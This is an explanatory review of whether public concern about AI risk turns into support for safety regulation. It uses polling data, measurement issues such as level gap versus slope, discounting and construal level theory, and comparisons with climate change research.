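# Whether public concern about AI risk turns into support for safety rules, compared with other distant harms

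## What a gap between concern and support is, and how it is measured

Public opinion about AI risk is what ordinary people believe, fear and want done about the harm that artificial intelligence (AI) might cause. The harms range from scams and lost jobs, which some people already experience, to the possibility that very capable systems escape human control. Lawmakers in many places have proposed rules to reduce these harms, such as requiring developers to test advanced systems for safety before releasing them. Worry about the harms may not lead people to support the rules, since people often say that climate change worries them and then do little about it. The gravest harms from AI seem even more remote than climate change, because nobody has lived through them, experts disagree about whether they will happen, and they may be years away.

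It is hard to tell from a poll whether concern about AI turns into support for rules. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of American adults say AI is developing too quickly. They might vote for strict rules, or they might be unwilling to give up even ten minutes for them. Some people who hardly worry support rules anyway because rules sound sensible, while some who worry a great deal distrust the government that would write them. People also use "gap" for several different quantities, which can lead to opposite conclusions from the same data.

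### Four things that polls run together

Concern means how worried people say they are about a harm, or how likely and serious they judge it to be. Pollsters have no standard question for it. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reported that 63% of registered voters were extremely or very worried about AI in December 2025. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked American adults whether AI's impact on the country over the next ten years would be positive or negative, and about four in ten chose negative. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) asked people in seven countries to rate AI on a seven-point scale from "always an opportunity" to "always a risk". A person can be very worried about AI and still expect it to do more good than harm, so pollsters who ask people to weigh the two will tend to count fewer people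 as concerned than pollsters who ask only about worry.

Policy support means saying one favours a particular rule, such as mandatory safety testing of advanced AI. Many polls instead measure attitudes to regulation in general. Lundgren and Tallberg asked how far people agreed that "AI requires regulation". Annenberg's researchers asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate it. Someone who thinks existing laws suffice could agree with Lundgren and Tallberg's statement and still tell Annenberg that the government has done enough.

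Priority, or salience, is how high an issue ranks against other issues when a person names problems or decides how to vote. It can be low even when support is wide. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 66% of Americans wanted more regulation and 12% wanted less, yet AI ranked below inflation and the economy as an issue for the president and Congress. Pollsters often try to measure priority by asking people to rate goals one at a time, but this does not work very well because people can rate every goal as important. In the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), about 8 in 10 Americans gave human control of AI one of the top two ratings of importance. About as many gave the protection of workers one of those ratings, and majorities did the same for the environment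 and economic growth.

Costly action means spending money or time, or casting a vote, rather than answering a survey. Kaiser and Wilson (2019), in *The Campbell Paradigm as a Behavior-Predictive Reinterpretation of the Classical Tripartite Model*, treat the difference as one of degree. Ticking a box on a questionnaire takes a little effort, giving money to a campaign takes more, and a person's attitude shows in how much they will give up for its sake. Researchers have seldom measured the more demanding actions for AI. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, drew on a database of survey questions from 189 public-opinion studies, none later than 2023. About 88% of the questions were about what people know or believe, 4% about what they feel and 7% about how they behave.

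People have long suspected that what we say doesn't match what we do. *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior* (Ajzen, Fishbein and colleagues, 2021) describes the study that made this suspicion famous. In 1934, LaPiere reported travelling across the United States with a young Chinese couple, whom restaurants and hotels served courteously almost everywhere. When he later wrote to ask each establishment whether it would accept Chinese guests, nearly all that replied said no. A later critic noted that the person who answered the letter may not have been the person at the desk. By the late 1960s, psychologists had published at least 45 studies comparing what people said with what they did. Wicker's 1969 review of these studies found correlations rarely above 0.30 and often near zero, where 1 would mean that attitudes predict behaviour perfectly.

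Kaiser and Wilson have an explanation for weak results of this kind that does not require anyone to be insincere. They borrow the Rasch model, which researchers also use to score exam questions of different difficulty:

log [p / (1 − p)] = attitude − cost

Here p is the chance that a person takes a given action. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that someone's attitude exceeds the difficulty of ticking a box by 1 unit and falls 2 units short of the difficulty of donating. The chance that they tick the box is then 73%, and the chance that they donate is 12%. The model therefore predicts a steep drop from "I support this" to "I gave money for this" even for a perfectly consistent person. *Psychological barriers moderate the attitude-behavior gap for climate change* describes a similar pattern in environmental research, in which attitudes have less effect on whether people take an action the harder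 it is.

Campbell, the psychologist who had the original idea, saw that it has a circularity problem. If researchers infer an attitude from behaviour, the attitude can hardly explain that same behaviour. Kaiser and Wilson avoid this by measuring the attitude with one set of responses and predicting a different set, as they did with voting intentions and reported votes in the 1984 American presidential election. For AI, almost nobody has collected data on the responses that demand more of people.

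### From distance to the ballot

A distant harm must pass through three steps to change politics. Distance affects how concerned people are, concern affects whether they support rules, and support affects how much priority they give the issue and whether they will make sacrifices to act on it. The complaint that people worry about climate change but do nothing conflates the last two steps. It covers both people who worry but reject a carbon tax, whose concern doesn't become support, and people who favour the tax but vote on the price of petrol, whose support doesn't become a priority.

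Psychological distance is how far a harm feels from oneself, and psychologists distinguish four kinds. A harm can be distant in time, such as a loss of control over AI in 2060 compared with a scam next week, or in place, such as an accident in another country's power grid. It can be socially distant, affecting strangers rather than oneself or one's children. It can also be hypothetically distant, meaning that it may well never happen. Two bodies of theory give reasons to expect people to respond less strongly to distant harms. Construal level theory holds that people think of distant things abstractly and near things concretely. The other is the study of discounting, the habit of giving a loss less weight because it is delayed, uncertain or someone else's.

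Small changes in survey wording can shift the social distance of a harm. In a survey of 2,519 American adults in October 2025, the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that 48.6% saw AI as very or extremely risky for society, while 34.7% saw it as that risky for the average American. The 14-point difference is a little odd logically, since society is made up of these same Americans. It may arise because "society" makes people think of elections, news and the job market, while "the average American" makes them think of one person's daily life.

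The chain is a simplification that leaves out at least one plausible route, in which distance lowers support without lowering concern. Someone may be convinced that AI could end in catastrophe, but expect it in 2080 and see no hurry about rules. The second link, from concern to support, can also break solely because people lack efficacy, the belief that a proposed response would work. A frightened person who thinks a testing law would be useless has no reason to favour it.

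### Level gap and slope

The level gap is the share of people who are concerned minus the share who support a rule. Anyone can calculate it from two published percentages, which is probably why commentators use it so often. The slope is how much higher support is among concerned people than among unconcerned people, and measuring it requires both answers from the same people.

In an invented group of 1,000 people, 600 are concerned about AI and 400 are not. A rule that requires safety tests is supported by 80% of the concerned (480 people) and 60% of the unconcerned (240 people). In total, 720 people, or 72%, support the rule, while 60% are concerned about AI.

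The level gap is 60 − 72, or −12 points. On that measure there is no shortfall to explain, since more people support the rule than are concerned about the harm. The slope is 80 − 60, or 20 points, so concerned people are more likely to support the rule, but the link is loose because most unconcerned people support it too. A campaigner could look at the same 1,000 people and call the 120 of the 600 concerned people who do not support the rule the gap.

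The level gap is negative only because the 240 unconcerned supporters outnumber those 120 concerned people who hold back. It is always the difference between these two groups, and so it cannot reveal whether worry moves anybody. Two more invented publics, with the same 60% concerned and the same 72% in favour, make this plain:

| Invented public | Support among 600 concerned | Support among 400 unconcerned | Level gap | Slope |
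|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 480 (80%) | 240 (60%) | −12 | 20 |
| Concern makes no difference | 432 (72%) | 288 (72%) | −12 | 0 |
| Concern matters as much as it can | 600 (100%) | 120 (30%) | −12 | 70 |

A newspaper would print the same headline about all three publics. If a safety campaign made more people worry, support might rise steeply in the last public, but there would be no reason to expect any change in the one where concern makes no difference to support.

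In real surveys, the level gap also depends on which worry one compares with support, so the same questionnaire can show a large gap or almost none. In Annenberg's survey of June and July 2026, 67.9% of adults said the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 39.5% expected AI's effect on the country to be negative, which gives a level gap of −28 points. The gap is −10 points if one instead uses the 58.0% who expected a negative effect on jobs, and +1 if one uses the 69.1% who expected a negative effect on privacy and data security.

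When people answer on scales rather than yes or no, researchers usually estimate the slope with a regression. They often report the coefficient in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how spread out the answers are, to compare a five-point scale with a seven-point one. A coefficient of 0.5 would mean that people one SD higher on concern are, on average, half an SD higher on support. For the yes-or-no answers in the invented example, the coefficient is 0.22. Regression also lets researchers compare people of the same age, education or country. Even so, the slope is only an association. Someone who already dislikes technology companies may report both more concern and more support for rules, without the concern having caused the support.

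Coefficients in SD units also show how much an effect can shrink between concern and support. Suppose that describing a harm as near raises concern by 0.3 SD, and that each SD of concern brings 0.22 SD of support. Support should then rise by 0.3 × 0.22, or about 0.07 SD, which a survey of ordinary size could easily miss. This calculation assumes that the slope is causal and that distance affects support only through concern, and either assumption may be wrong. If an experiment changes concern but not measured support, the link may be weak, or the sample may have been too small to detect the effect.

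### Making support compete with something

People easily approve of a policy when they give up nothing for it, so several study designs make them trade one thing for another. One is the conjoint experiment, in which people choose between policy packages whose features vary at random. Lundgren and Tallberg ran one in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each for the workplace, policing and warfare. Each proposal aimed either at people's safety or at technological innovation, came from either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. Respondents picked one proposal from each pair and then rated both from 1 to 7.

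Because features are combined at random, a difference in how often people pick safety proposals must come from the safety aim itself. Lundgren and Tallberg found a difference of 12 percentage points, in effect 56% against 44%. That figure understates the preference somewhat, because both proposals had the same aim in about 43% of the pairs. In the remaining pairs, the split works out to roughly 60 to 40. Both proposals always regulated AI, and respondents could not choose to leave it alone or see a price. The design is therefore good for learning which rules people prefer, but much weaker for learning how strongly they want any rules at all.

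A forced choice that states a trade-off comes closer to that. In the Fox News poll, 8 in 10 voters chose careful development and 2 in 10 chose speed to stay ahead of countries like China. Willingness-to-pay questions go further by asking whether respondents would pay for a policy themselves. Researchers might tell some people, chosen at random, that a safety programme would add $5 a month to their taxes and tell others $50, then measure how fast support falls as the price rises. The payment is usually hypothetical, so people tend to overstate what they would pay, but the rate of decline is informative even if the level of support is too high.

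The classic way to measure priority is to ask an open question about the most important problem facing the country. The interviewer offers no list, so respondents have to think of AI unprompted and choose it over problems such as inflation. A voter who ranks AI third is counted the same as one who has never thought about it, so the public may care a good deal about AI even if few people name it.

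None of these designs isolates the effect of distance. To do that, researchers randomly vary how distant a harm seems. For example, half the participants might read about an AI disaster expected within five years, and half about the same disaster in fifty. Random assignment means that any reliable difference in their answers comes from the text they read, but distance may not be the cause. A reader who learns that a disaster is five years away may also conclude that scientists understand it better or that it is more certain to happen. Careful experimenters therefore state the probability in both versions and afterwards ask participants how near and how likely the harm seemed.

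### Where the answers mislead

Some people agree with whatever an interviewer puts to them. Dreksler and colleagues cite a 2022 Ipsos poll in which 12% of respondents claimed to know a great deal or a fair amount about a politician who did not exist, and Pew Research Center work in which 4 to 7% of people in opt-in online polls gave bogus answers that leaned towards yes. Lundgren and Tallberg's item on whether AI requires regulation can be affected by this, since agreeing with it counts as support. If a survey measures concern by agreement as well, these respondents inflate both figures and the slope between them, because they count as concerned and supportive whatever they think. Annenberg's choice between too little and too much is less prone to this problem.

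Measured support also depends on whether a survey offers a "don't know" option. Only 11% of the questions in the database that Dreksler and colleagues used had one. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), includes a survey in which 41% of Americans said federal AI rules would not go far enough and 27% said they would go too far, with more than a third unsure. In Annenberg's survey, 68% said too little and 1% were unsure. The comparison is rough because the first question was about future rules and the second was about the record so far, but a good part of the extra support may come from people who would have chosen "don't know" if they had seen that option.

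Questions that don't ask respondents to give anything up are a deeper problem, because people can answer them sincerely and the answers can still predict nothing. David Byler, head of research at the polling firm Noble Predictive Insights, said in Mountain Media News' *Most Americans want government to regulate artificial intelligence* that "you don't lose anything by regulating AI" if you have a normal job outside the industry. Lundgren and Tallberg found that even the features people liked less, such as rule-writing by technology firms, had average ratings above the middle of the scale. They take this as a sign of broad support for regulation, but people might also give such ratings because they lose nothing by approving, and the ratings alone cannot show which explanation is right.

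Questions that are easy to agree with also bunch answers at the top of the scale. If 90% of the unconcerned already support a rule, the slope cannot exceed 10 points however much concern matters, and an experiment that makes the harm seem nearer has few people left to persuade. A null result is then weak evidence that distance doesn't matter. The remedy is to ask about a stricter rule or one that costs people money.

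Random error has the opposite effect from yes-saying and flattens the slope. Annenberg's researchers interviewed most of their sample twice, about four months apart, and the correlation between a person's two answers was 0.64 on AI's national impact and 0.55 on building data centres nearby. By a standard formula, two questions with that much error could correlate at no more than about 0.59 (the square root of 0.64 × 0.55), even if people's underlying views on the two subjects matched perfectly. Some people probably did change their minds, since opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points in those months, so the ceiling for answers given on a single day is probably higher. Averaging several questions on the same subject reduces the error, but 65% of the measures in the database that Dreksler and colleagues used rely on a single question.

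The last common mistake is to compare a general worry with support for a specific rule. Ajzen and Fishbein (1977), in *Attitude-Behavior Relations*, reviewed the research and concluded that attitudes predict behaviour strongly only when the two match at least in their target and in the action involved. Ajzen and colleagues later attributed early failures to predict behaviour from attitudes to such mismatches. "Worried about AI" and "in favour of mandatory testing for the most advanced systems" match in neither respect, and someone worried about losing a trucking job has no particular reason to favour the testing. In polling for CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but very few wanted to stop AI completely; they preferred to slow it down. The size of the gap between concern and support therefore depends on the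 rule, since it is very large for a ban but may hardly exist for a slowdown.

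## How distance in time, place and likelihood could lower the weight given to a harm

Psychologists and economists have proposed several ways in which distance could change the weight people give to a harm. Some predict less support for rules as a harm becomes more remote, but others predict more support, at least for certain rules. Experiments have supported some of these proposals much better than others.

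### Discounting

Economists have traditionally assumed that the weight of a delayed loss shrinks by the same fraction every year. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) reviewed tests of that model and found that virtually every assumption behind it fails in at least some situations. People's choices, and those of pigeons, tend to follow a hyperbola instead:

V = A / (1 + kD)

In the formula V = A/(1 + kD), A is the weight a harm would have if it happened today, D is the delay in years, k is how steeply the person discounts, and V is the weight that remains. If A is 100 and k is 0.1 a year, a harm two years away keeps a weight of 100/1.2, or 83, and one twenty years away keeps 100/3, or 33. If the weight instead shrank by a constant fraction each year and was also 83 after two years, it would be only 16 after twenty.

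The hyperbolic discount curve is steep at first and then flattens. Moving a disaster from today to ten years from now halves its weight, while moving it from fifty years away to sixty only lowers its weight from 17% to 14% of that of a disaster today. If people discount AI risk this way, a safety rule should lose much more support when experts move their forecast of a disaster from 2027 to 2037 than when they move it from 2076 to 2086.

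How much support a rule loses through discounting also depends on what the rule costs. Suppose a rule would certainly prevent the harm but would cost a voter 50 now, on the same scale. The voter should favour it if the harm is two years off, and so has a weight of 83, but oppose it if the harm is twenty years off and has a weight of 33. If the rule costs the voter nothing, any remaining weight is enough to justify it. Discounting therefore predicts hardly any drop in support when a poll question asks people to give nothing up, and a larger drop when the question includes a price.

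Support for a rule can also depend on when it starts. Say that a rule costs 60 and prevents a harm of 100 ten years later. If the cost is due today, it outweighs the harm, which is discounted to 50. If both come twenty years later, the cost is discounted to 20 and the harm to 25, so the rule looks worthwhile. Someone who discounts hyperbolically could sincerely favour strict AI rules that begin in 2046 and then turn against them as 2046 approaches.

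A similar formula describes how people treat harms that may never happen:

V = A / (1 + hΘ), where Θ = (1 − p)/p

Here p is the probability of the harm, Θ is the odds against it, and h is how steeply the person discounts for those odds. At a probability of 5%, the odds against are 19 to 1. With h = 1, the formula reduces to the size of the harm times its probability, as an actuary would calculate it, so a harm of size 100 has a weight of 100/20, or 5. A person with a higher h gives unlikely harms less weight than this (only 2.6 at h = 2), and a person with an h below 1 gives them more.

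People also discount what happens to others. In *Social Discounting*, Jones and Rachlin (2006) asked participants to imagine a list of the hundred people closest to them, then choose between money for themselves and $75 for the person at a given place on the list. The amount they would give up fell with social distance, again along a hyperbola. An AI accident in another country is probably remote mostly because its victims are strangers. Social discounting predicts that people will be less willing to pay for rules that mainly protect foreigners or future generations than for rules that protect their own families.

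Researchers fitted all these formulas to choices about personal gains and losses, usually money, so applying them to public policy is an assumption. Someone answering a question about mandatory testing may be thinking about what a government owes its citizens rather than comparing payoffs. Trope and Liberman (2003), in *Temporal Construal*, cite evidence that people discount losses less steeply than gains, and large rewards less steeply than small ones. An AI disaster would be a very large loss, so a value of k taken from choices about small rewards would probably exaggerate how much people discount it. Dread can also add weight to a delayed harm, because waiting for something terrible is itself unpleasant.

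Coleman and DeSteno (2024) point out in *Intertemporal Empathy Decline* that different kinds of distance do not necessarily compound, and some evidence suggests that people discount the future less on other people's behalf than on their own. Multiplying the discounts together may therefore give too low a weight. By that method, a harm twenty years off with a 5% probability would have a weight of about 1.7 out of 100, and even less if it struck strangers.

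### Small chances that weigh too much

Most people seem to give a small chance of loss more weight than an actuary would. Tversky and Kahneman (1992) asked 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford to choose between gambles and sure sums of money. The median student treated a 5% chance of losing $100 as equivalent to losing $8 for certain, although the average loss is only $5. For a 50% chance of losing $100, the median was $42, which is less than the average loss of $50.

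Tversky and Kahneman described the pattern with a weighting function, which converts a stated probability p into the weight that people act on:

w(p) = p^δ / [p^δ + (1 − p)^δ]^(1/δ)

Their median estimate of δ for losses was 0.69. With that value, people treat a 5% chance as if it were about 11%, and a 50% chance as if it were about 45%. (The 11% is larger than the $8 might suggest because the model also assumes that each further dollar of loss hurts slightly less than the one before.)

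Applied to AI, this predicts more support for preventing a rare disaster than the odds alone would justify. People would still care less about a 5% risk than about a 50% risk, but the weight they give a harm would fall more slowly than its probability. Between 50% and 5%, the probability drops tenfold, but the weight drops only about fourfold.

The function also gives more value to eliminating a risk than to reducing it by the same amount. The weight is about 17 for a 10% risk and 11 for a 5% risk, so a rule that cuts a risk from 10% to 5% is worth about 6, while one that cuts it from 5% to zero is worth 11. Few AI safety rules could honestly promise to eliminate a risk, so campaigners who rely on the public's fear of rare disasters may get only part of the benefit.

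This function and the odds formula partly conflict. Setting h to about 0.42 makes the odds formula give a weight of 11 at a probability of 5%, but the weight at 50% is then 70, far from the students' answers. Their choices are better evidence about moderately small risks than the actuary's h of 1, but 25 graduate students considering modest sums are a weak basis for predicting how the public will respond to a catastrophe.

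Tversky and Kahneman's weighting function fits well only for probabilities between 5% and 95%. Closer to zero, they wrote, people may either greatly overweight a chance or ignore it. A voter who puts the probability of human extinction from AI at one in a thousand is well below that range and might do either. The students in their study also saw the exact odds, whereas experts give the public very different estimates of the risk from AI.

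### Abstract and concrete thinking

According to construal level theory, people picture distant events more abstractly than near ones, which affects the weight they give those events indirectly. In one of Trope and Liberman's experiments, people chose between two descriptions of everyday actions. For "locking a door", the choices were "securing the house", which is the purpose, and "putting a key in the lock", which is the method. People chose the purpose more often when they imagined doing these things sometime next year than when they imagined doing them tomorrow. In another experiment, people sorted 38 objects for a camping trip into fewer, broader groups when the trip was months away than when it was the coming weekend.

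The proposed explanation is that we think about distant events in general terms out of habit. We usually learn the details of an event only as it approaches, so we get used to thinking this way and continue even when we have the same information about a distant event as about a near one. In *Construal-level theory of psychological distance* (2010), Trope and Liberman applied the idea to all four kinds of psychological distance.

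If they are right, distance makes an option more attractive when its general idea is better than its details, and less attractive when the reverse is true. For example, they found that people who wanted a radio for listening to music cared more about the sound, and less about the built-in clock, when choosing for the more distant future.

A rule that requires safety tests for advanced AI has an appealing general idea, protecting people from a dangerous technology. Its drawbacks are mostly details, such as a higher price or a few months' wait for a useful product. People who think about the rule abstractly should give more weight to the protection and less to the drawbacks, so distance should raise support. Distance should lower support among people who object to the general idea more than to the details. A libertarian, for example, might find "government control of software" repugnant but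 hardly mind the paperwork for companies.

Distance could also lower support by weakening fear. Trope and Liberman accept that strong feelings usually attach to concrete details, so a disaster that people picture only in general terms should frighten them less. But they don't think distance always has this effect. When people chose a film to put themselves in a good mood, distance made them care more about whether it was funny, because being funny was the point of the film.

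The harm and the rule can be at different distances. AI proposals usually ask people to accept drawbacks soon in order to prevent a disaster later. People will then probably picture the drawbacks in detail and the disaster only vaguely, which should weaken support. If the rule also started later, its drawbacks would become vaguer too. An experiment that changes only the date of the disaster therefore tests a different prediction from one that changes the date of the rule.

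The theory allows so many predictions that it could fit almost any survey result. Wang, Hurlstone and colleagues (2019) noted a similar ambiguity for climate action in *Climate Change From a Distance*. In three studies, they found that how abstractly people thought was unrelated to how distant climate change seemed to them.

A more basic problem is that distance may have almost no effect on how abstractly people think. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 11,775 participants in 78 laboratories across 27 countries and regions. Participants made the same kind of choice as in the door-locking example, with a separate experiment for each kind of distance. Distance in time increased abstraction by 0.08 SD, compared with 0.92 in the original study. Distance in place increased it by 0.04 SD, compared with 0.55, and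 distance in likelihood increased it by 0.03 SD. Greater social distance seemed to make people think more concretely, by 0.27 SD, but this effect disappeared when the researchers adjusted for how pleasant the answers sounded.

Other replications have also had poor results. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a conference presentation, reported that 19 of 20 randomly chosen published studies failed to replicate when repeated with samples 2.5 times as large as the originals. The evidence is only a little better for the more specific claim that distance makes people stricter about morality, which would help to explain why they might put principles before costs. *Replication of Experiments Evaluating Impact of Psychological Distance on Moral Judgment* (Žeželj and Jokić, 2014) reported four large studies that found the expected effect for social distance but no systematic effect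 for distance in time.

*The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a commentary on the multi-laboratory study, defends the theory. It attributes the study's result partly to inattentive participants and poor translations, and reports a reanalysis and a new experiment that both found an effect of time. Inattention alone could hardly explain why the average effect was 0.08 when the original was 0.92. If attentive people showed the original effect and inattentive people showed none, roughly nine in ten participants would have to have been inattentive. Time may well have a small effect, but probably one too small to change support for a law very much. Distance could still affect support in some other way, since Calderon and colleagues tested only whether it changes how abstractly people think.

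### Feeling less for future victims

Coleman and DeSteno ran four experiments with a total of 4,698 Americans to test whether people feel less distress about future suffering than about present suffering, a pattern they call intertemporal empathy decline.

In the first experiment, 399 people read about Mary, who breaks her ankle while jogging in either 2022 or 2047. They rated how distressed they felt and how much pain Mary was in. Distress was 0.23 SD lower when the injury happened in 2047, while the difference in predicted pain was too small to distinguish from chance. People apparently accept that a broken ankle will hurt just as much in 2047, but it bothers them less. In the second experiment, 672 people read about Mary having trouble breathing, and distress dropped by a similar amount, 0.28 SD.

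The third experiment involved real money. Coleman and DeSteno told 2,448 people that they could give up to $20 to a charity that reduces air pollution, and that the researchers would carry out the decisions of five participants picked at random. Half read that donations would help people alive today, and half that they would help people 200 years from now. Empathy was 0.34 SD lower for the future victims, but donations were only 0.09 SD lower, averaging $9.89 compared with $10.50, a drop of 6%. Coleman and DeSteno attribute the smaller gifts to the weaker empathy. That may be right, but participants rated their empathy after deciding how much to give, so some may have reported feelings that fitted their decision.

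If support for safety rules comes from distress about the victims, these results predict slightly less support when the victims live further in the future. But in the second experiment, people who had read about the future Mary agreed more strongly that future people's lives should count as much as those of people today (4.33 compared with 3.81 on a seven-point scale). They were also less reluctant to treat 300 patients in fifty years instead of three now, although both groups still leaned towards treating the three. A campaign about people whom AI might harm in 2050 could therefore upset its audience less than a campaign about present victims, but do more to convince them that future people deserve protection.

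The decline was also easy to reverse. In the fourth experiment, some of the 1,179 participants spent 30 seconds imagining the expression on Mary's face and the sounds she was making. They felt as much empathy for a Mary 200 years in the future as other participants felt for one in the present. Harm from AI may be harder to imagine this way. Nearly everyone has heard somebody wheeze, but Coleman and DeSteno acknowledge that people have little past experience to draw on when they imagine harm from technology that does not exist yet.

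### Reading about a risk and living through it

The psychologist Elke Weber argued in 2006 that global warming failed to scare people because they knew about it mainly from descriptions. She argued that people worry when a danger provokes a gut reaction, and that personal experience provokes one much more reliably than statistics do, so a person can believe a forecast without worrying about it.

Experience is also a poor guide to rare events, because most people's experience doesn't include them. Suppose a disaster has a 5% chance of happening each year. Over ten years, about 60% of people who face that risk independently will never see it happen (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). If they judge by experience, they will treat the risk as close to zero. The other 40% will have seen it at least once and may well overestimate it, especially if it happened recently.

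This helps to reconcile Weber's account with Tversky and Kahneman's finding that people overweight small chances. The students in their study read the odds on a screen and had no other information about them. A person who reads that AI has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and believes it, may treat it as an 11% chance. Someone who has used a chatbot every day for three years without anything going wrong may give the risk almost no weight, even after hearing the same experts.

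If this account is right, rules against AI scams should win support more easily than rules against losing control of AI, because many people have come across scams. Support for rules against catastrophe should jump after a frightening incident and fade if several quiet years follow. Campaigners may not be able to produce the same effect by making a remote harm sound closer. *Psychological distance and pro-environmental behavior* (2025) notes that many scholars recommend this for climate change, but that there is little evidence that it works on its own.

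Anyone free to choose among these mechanisms after seeing a survey result could explain almost any result. To test them, researchers need to specify beforehand the kind of rule and the kind of distance they have in mind, because the predictions depend on both:

| Mechanism | Remoteness lowers support when | Remoteness has little effect, or raises support, when |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting for delay | The rule imposes costs soon | The rule costs people nothing, or its costs also come later |
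| Discounting for odds | The rule is costly and the harm seems unlikely | The rule costs people nothing |
| Social discounting | The rule is costly and mainly protects strangers | People expect the rule to protect their own families too |
| Probability weighting | The chance is so small that people ignore it | The chance is small but noticeable, so that support falls less than the odds do |
| Construal level theory | The rule's general idea is unappealing, or support depends on vivid fear | The general idea is appealing and the drawbacks are details |
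| Intertemporal empathy decline | Support depends on distress about the victims | Picturing future victims makes people value future lives more |
| Described and experienced risk | People know the harm only from descriptions | People have recently lived through a similar harm |

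## What research on climate change and other remote harms found

Research only partly supports the popular explanation for inaction on climate change, which is that floods and droughts in 2080 feel too far away to matter. The explanation implies that most people regard climate change as distant, which is doubtful. It also implies that people who regard it as near are more willing to act, which is partly true. Experiments have given only patchy support to a third implication, that making climate change feel nearer would persuade some of the people who see it as distant to act.

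### How distant climate change feels

Climate change did not seem especially distant to the British public even in 2010. *The Psychological Distance of Climate Change* (Spence, Poortinga and Pidgeon, 2012) analysed interviews with 1,822 people across Great Britain. Asked when Britain would start feeling the effects, 41% said it already was, and very few said in more than fifty years or never. About 53% agreed that climate change was likely to affect their local area, and 30% disagreed. Respondents tended to think developing countries would suffer most, but people can believe that and still expect Britain to be harmed.

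The Australians surveyed by Wang and colleagues also mostly saw climate change as likely and close in time, though somewhat more distant in place and in the people it would affect. *A systematic review of the psychological distance of climate change* (Keller, Marsh and colleagues, 2022), which covers 84 studies, found that people in relatively vulnerable countries of the Global South tended to feel closest to it. According to *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2026), van Valkengoed and colleagues used evidence of this kind in 2023 to argue that most people see climate change as real and immediate, and that those who see it as distant do not necessarily do less about it.

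If most people who do little about climate change already think it has arrived, distance can't be the main reason for their inaction. But the survey questions are easy to agree with. Someone could truthfully say that Britain is already feeling the effects because summers are warmer, while expecting the serious disasters around 2100.

### Who worries, and who would act

People who felt closer to climate change were more worried about it. In a study by Spence and colleagues, six measures of distance together accounted for 54% of the variation in concern. Uncertainty about climate change had the strongest association with concern. Among people who gave the same answers to the other questions, those who were one standard deviation (SD) more uncertain were 0.35 SD less concerned. The difference was 0.30 SD for doubting that climate change would affect "people like me", 0.18 SD for doubting that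 it would affect the local area, and 0.12 SD for expecting the effects later.

Some of the 54% comes from asking nearly the same question twice. The uncertainty score included agreement that "the seriousness of climate change is exaggerated", which is almost the same as saying one is not very concerned. Wang and colleagues found correlations of 0.79 and 0.74 between felt distance and scepticism about climate change in their two surveys, so distance scales of this kind evidently measure a good deal of scepticism.

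The same six measures explained less of the variation in whether people were prepared to greatly reduce their energy use (18%). Part of the difference may come from measurement, since Spence and colleagues averaged three questions about concern but asked only one about energy use. When they combined the distance measures into a single score and held concern constant, the association between distance and preparedness fell by about three quarters. This is what one would expect if distance reduced concern and low concern then reduced willingness to act, but also if people who didn't want to cut their energy use told themselves that climate change was remote. A survey taken at one time is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

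Wang and colleagues studied support for climate policy rather than energy use at home. They asked Australians which of five emissions policies they would vote for in a hypothetical referendum. The options ranged from no emissions cut at no cost to a 25% cut that lowered national income by $1,200 per person in 2020. People who felt more distant from climate change chose weaker policies, with correlations of −0.53 among 217 people in 2014 and −0.41 among 216 people in 2016. But after the researchers accounted for scepticism and several other traits, felt distance predicted almost nothing about the choice (coefficients of 0.02 and −0.02). Distance and scepticism overlap so much that it is hard to separate their effects with regression, so distance might still matter a little, but these surveys give no sign that it matters much to people who accept that climate change is real.

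Belief in distant harm can go with more support for climate policy. Brügger, Morton and Dessai (2015), in *Hand in Hand*, asked 612 people in Britain and 309 in Switzerland how likely climate change was to cause seven kinds of harm, both near their homes and far away. They also asked how people would vote on 14 policies to cut emissions. In Britain, each standard deviation of belief in distant harm went with 0.41 standard deviations more support, compared with 0.17 for belief in local harm. In Switzerland, the figures were 0.56 for distant harm and 0.09 for local harm, and the local figure was too small to distinguish from zero. Belief in local harm was more strongly linked to British respondents' willingness to take steps to protect themselves from the effects, with a coefficient of 0.33 compared with 0.08 for distant harm.

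This makes sense if people match the remedy to the problem. A national law to cut emissions does very little for one's own street, but it is a reasonable response to a worldwide danger. Brügger and colleagues recruited mostly through newspaper websites in Britain and an earlier research project in Switzerland, so the exact numbers may not hold for the general public. Still, people who expected serious harm abroad also tended to expect it at home, so "near" and "far" are clearly not opposite ends of one scale. It would be a mistake to count these people as feeling distant from climate change.

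### Experiments that tried to bring it closer

Only an experiment can show whether closeness changes what people support, and Keller and colleagues found 51 experiments that manipulated distance. Most described nearby or imminent effects to some participants and remote effects to others. Of these, 23 checked whether the descriptions changed how distant the effects seemed. Thirteen succeeded for every kind of distance they targeted, and another 7 partly succeeded.

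Several experiments found no difference in policy support, a few found more support when the effects were near, and a few found more when they were far away. Results for personal behaviour were similarly mixed. Keller and colleagues did not combine the results into an average, so they could have missed a small positive effect of closeness. If closeness raised support by only 0.07 SD, an experiment would need roughly 3,200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Most of the 51 experiments had fewer than a thousand participants in total.

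Some experimenters isolated the effect of distance by keeping the event the same and changing only how close it looked. Bashir and colleagues had Canadian students mark a year on a timeline that ended in either 2025 or 2085. The marked year looked closer to the present on the longer timeline. Students who saw that timeline felt closer to the year, and they reported greener intentions in one study and greener behaviour in another. Soliman and colleagues used the same method with 147 students and also made the year feel closer, but intentions did not change. None of these three studies measured support for a policy.

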